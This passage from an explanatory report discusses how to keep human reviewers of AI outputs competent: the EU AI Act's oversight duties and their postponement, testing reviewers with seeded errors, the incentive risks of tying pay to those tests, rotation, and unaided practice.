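The EU AI Act is much less specific. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk AI systems to allow effective human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority". Neither article specifies how much recent practice is enough, how to test competence or when a test result expires, so a person could qualify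 when appointed and then approve a system's recommendations for two years without being tested again.

These duties don't apply yet. The law firm VdA reports that they will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers the part of the Act that contains both articles. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also weakened the Act's separate duty on AI literacy. Organizations must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

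The EU appears to have published no guidance on how to measure an overseer's competence. The European Office of Cyprus reports in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* that the Commission planned guidelines for 2026 on applying the high-risk requirements and on users' obligations. The draft the Commission released in May deals with an earlier step, deciding whether a system is high-risk at all, as Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Many review pipelines, such as those that only compare chatbot answers for training, will probably fall outside the high-risk rules anyway.

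The reactor rules are a better model for a pipeline, but they measure practice in hours, and a reviewer could spend those hours approving outputs without reading them. Gan and Gan propose keeping the rules' three elements (regular practice, periodic tests and a supervised return after a lapse) but basing the amount of practice on the detection rate the organization needs.

### What repeated testing does to reviewers

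Testing the 30 reviewers in the earlier example takes 750 hours. Repeating the test every quarter would take 3,000 hours a year, or about 6% of the team's time if each person works 1,700 hours a year. Retesting only after a long gap in practice or a new model release, and only on the kinds of output affected, would take less time.

The tests can also feel like surveillance. Seeded errors work best when reviewers can't distinguish them from real work, so any output might be a test. Estimating fatigue takes more information, such as when people take breaks and how their speed changes during the day. There seems to be little direct evidence about how reviewers of AI outputs react to this monitoring. At a minimum, the people running a pipeline could tell reviewers that some outputs are tests, show them their results and pay them for the time the tests take.

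Tying pay to the results is riskier. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 rejects 10% of sound outputs and catches 59% of seeded errors. If the company pays a bonus for each error caught, the reviewer can earn more by rejecting outputs more readily. Rejecting 30% of sound outputs would raise the catch rate to 84%, though the reviewer would be no better at telling sound outputs from faulty ones. With 950 sound outputs, false alarms would rise from 95 to 285. Too large a penalty for false alarms would push reviewers towards approving doubtful work.

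Paying reviewers according to their d′ would remove the direct reward for rejecting more outputs, but they could still earn more by avoiding difficult outputs or learning to recognize the planted errors. They might also stop admitting when they don't know, and the pipeline would lose a useful warning.

Short tests are too noisy to be a fair basis for pay. On a test with 20 seeded errors, two reviewers who each catch 70% of errors on average will score at least 15 percentage points apart about two times in five. Using the results to assign review work and training is safer, because a wrong assignment harms the reviewer less than a wrong pay cut and the next test can correct it.

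Using AI to score reviewers could also bring a company under the EU rules described above. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) gives performance management as an example of a high-risk purpose and says that involving a person does not change a system's classification. A company that built an AI system to evaluate its reviewers' work might need competent people to oversee that system too.

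### Rotation and practice without the tool

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that good oversight requires. They also worry that training on careless approvals could reinforce the problem. They want developers to add deliberate pauses at important decisions and to help users keep track of what an agent is doing. They want organizations that use agents to teach people to recognize fatigue, rotate them between duties, and give them work that preserves their professional skills. This is a position paper, so it supports these measures with earlier research but does not test them.

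Rotation can give reviewers a break or maintain their checking skills, but these purposes call for different schedules. Moving people to another task after an hour or two may relieve fatigue, and a longer spell away might counteract habituation, but neither necessarily keeps their skills in practice. For that, reviewers need regular turns at each kind of output they may have to check in an emergency. These turns leave them less time for the work they do best, so it makes sense to rotate only as many people as the pipeline would need as substitutes.

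Unaided practice can use simulated cases instead of live work. Gan and Gan cite research in medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice outperformed traditional clinical training for specific skills. But a simulator may not reproduce the full range of cases in routine work. Practice on real outputs covers more of that range, and the checker can examine those outputs afterwards, so errors that reviewers miss needn't reach users.

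Having reviewers do some of their checks without the AI tool could keep them in practice and keep measurements of their skill up to date. A reviewer who checks 40 outputs a day, a tenth of them unaided, would complete 880 unaided checks over 220 working days. If one in ten of those outputs contains a planted error, that gives 88 results a year, enough to estimate a detection rate of 70% to within about ten percentage points either way. The main drawback is that unaided work is slower, although someone also has to plant the errors and confirm that some of the other outputs are sound. A sudden drop in one person's skill would still take months to show up in their results, so the people running the pipeline should also track the team's average.

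Whether such practice preserves skill in reviewing AI outputs is still unknown. Gan and Gan propose a trial in which teams doing similar work receive an automated checker in random order and take repeated tests without it. Comparing teams that have the checker with teams still waiting for it would separate its effects from changes over time, which the Polish study could not do. The trial would also give some randomly chosen teams extra training. If those teams kept their detection rates while the other teams' rates fell, organizations would have good reason to pay for the training.
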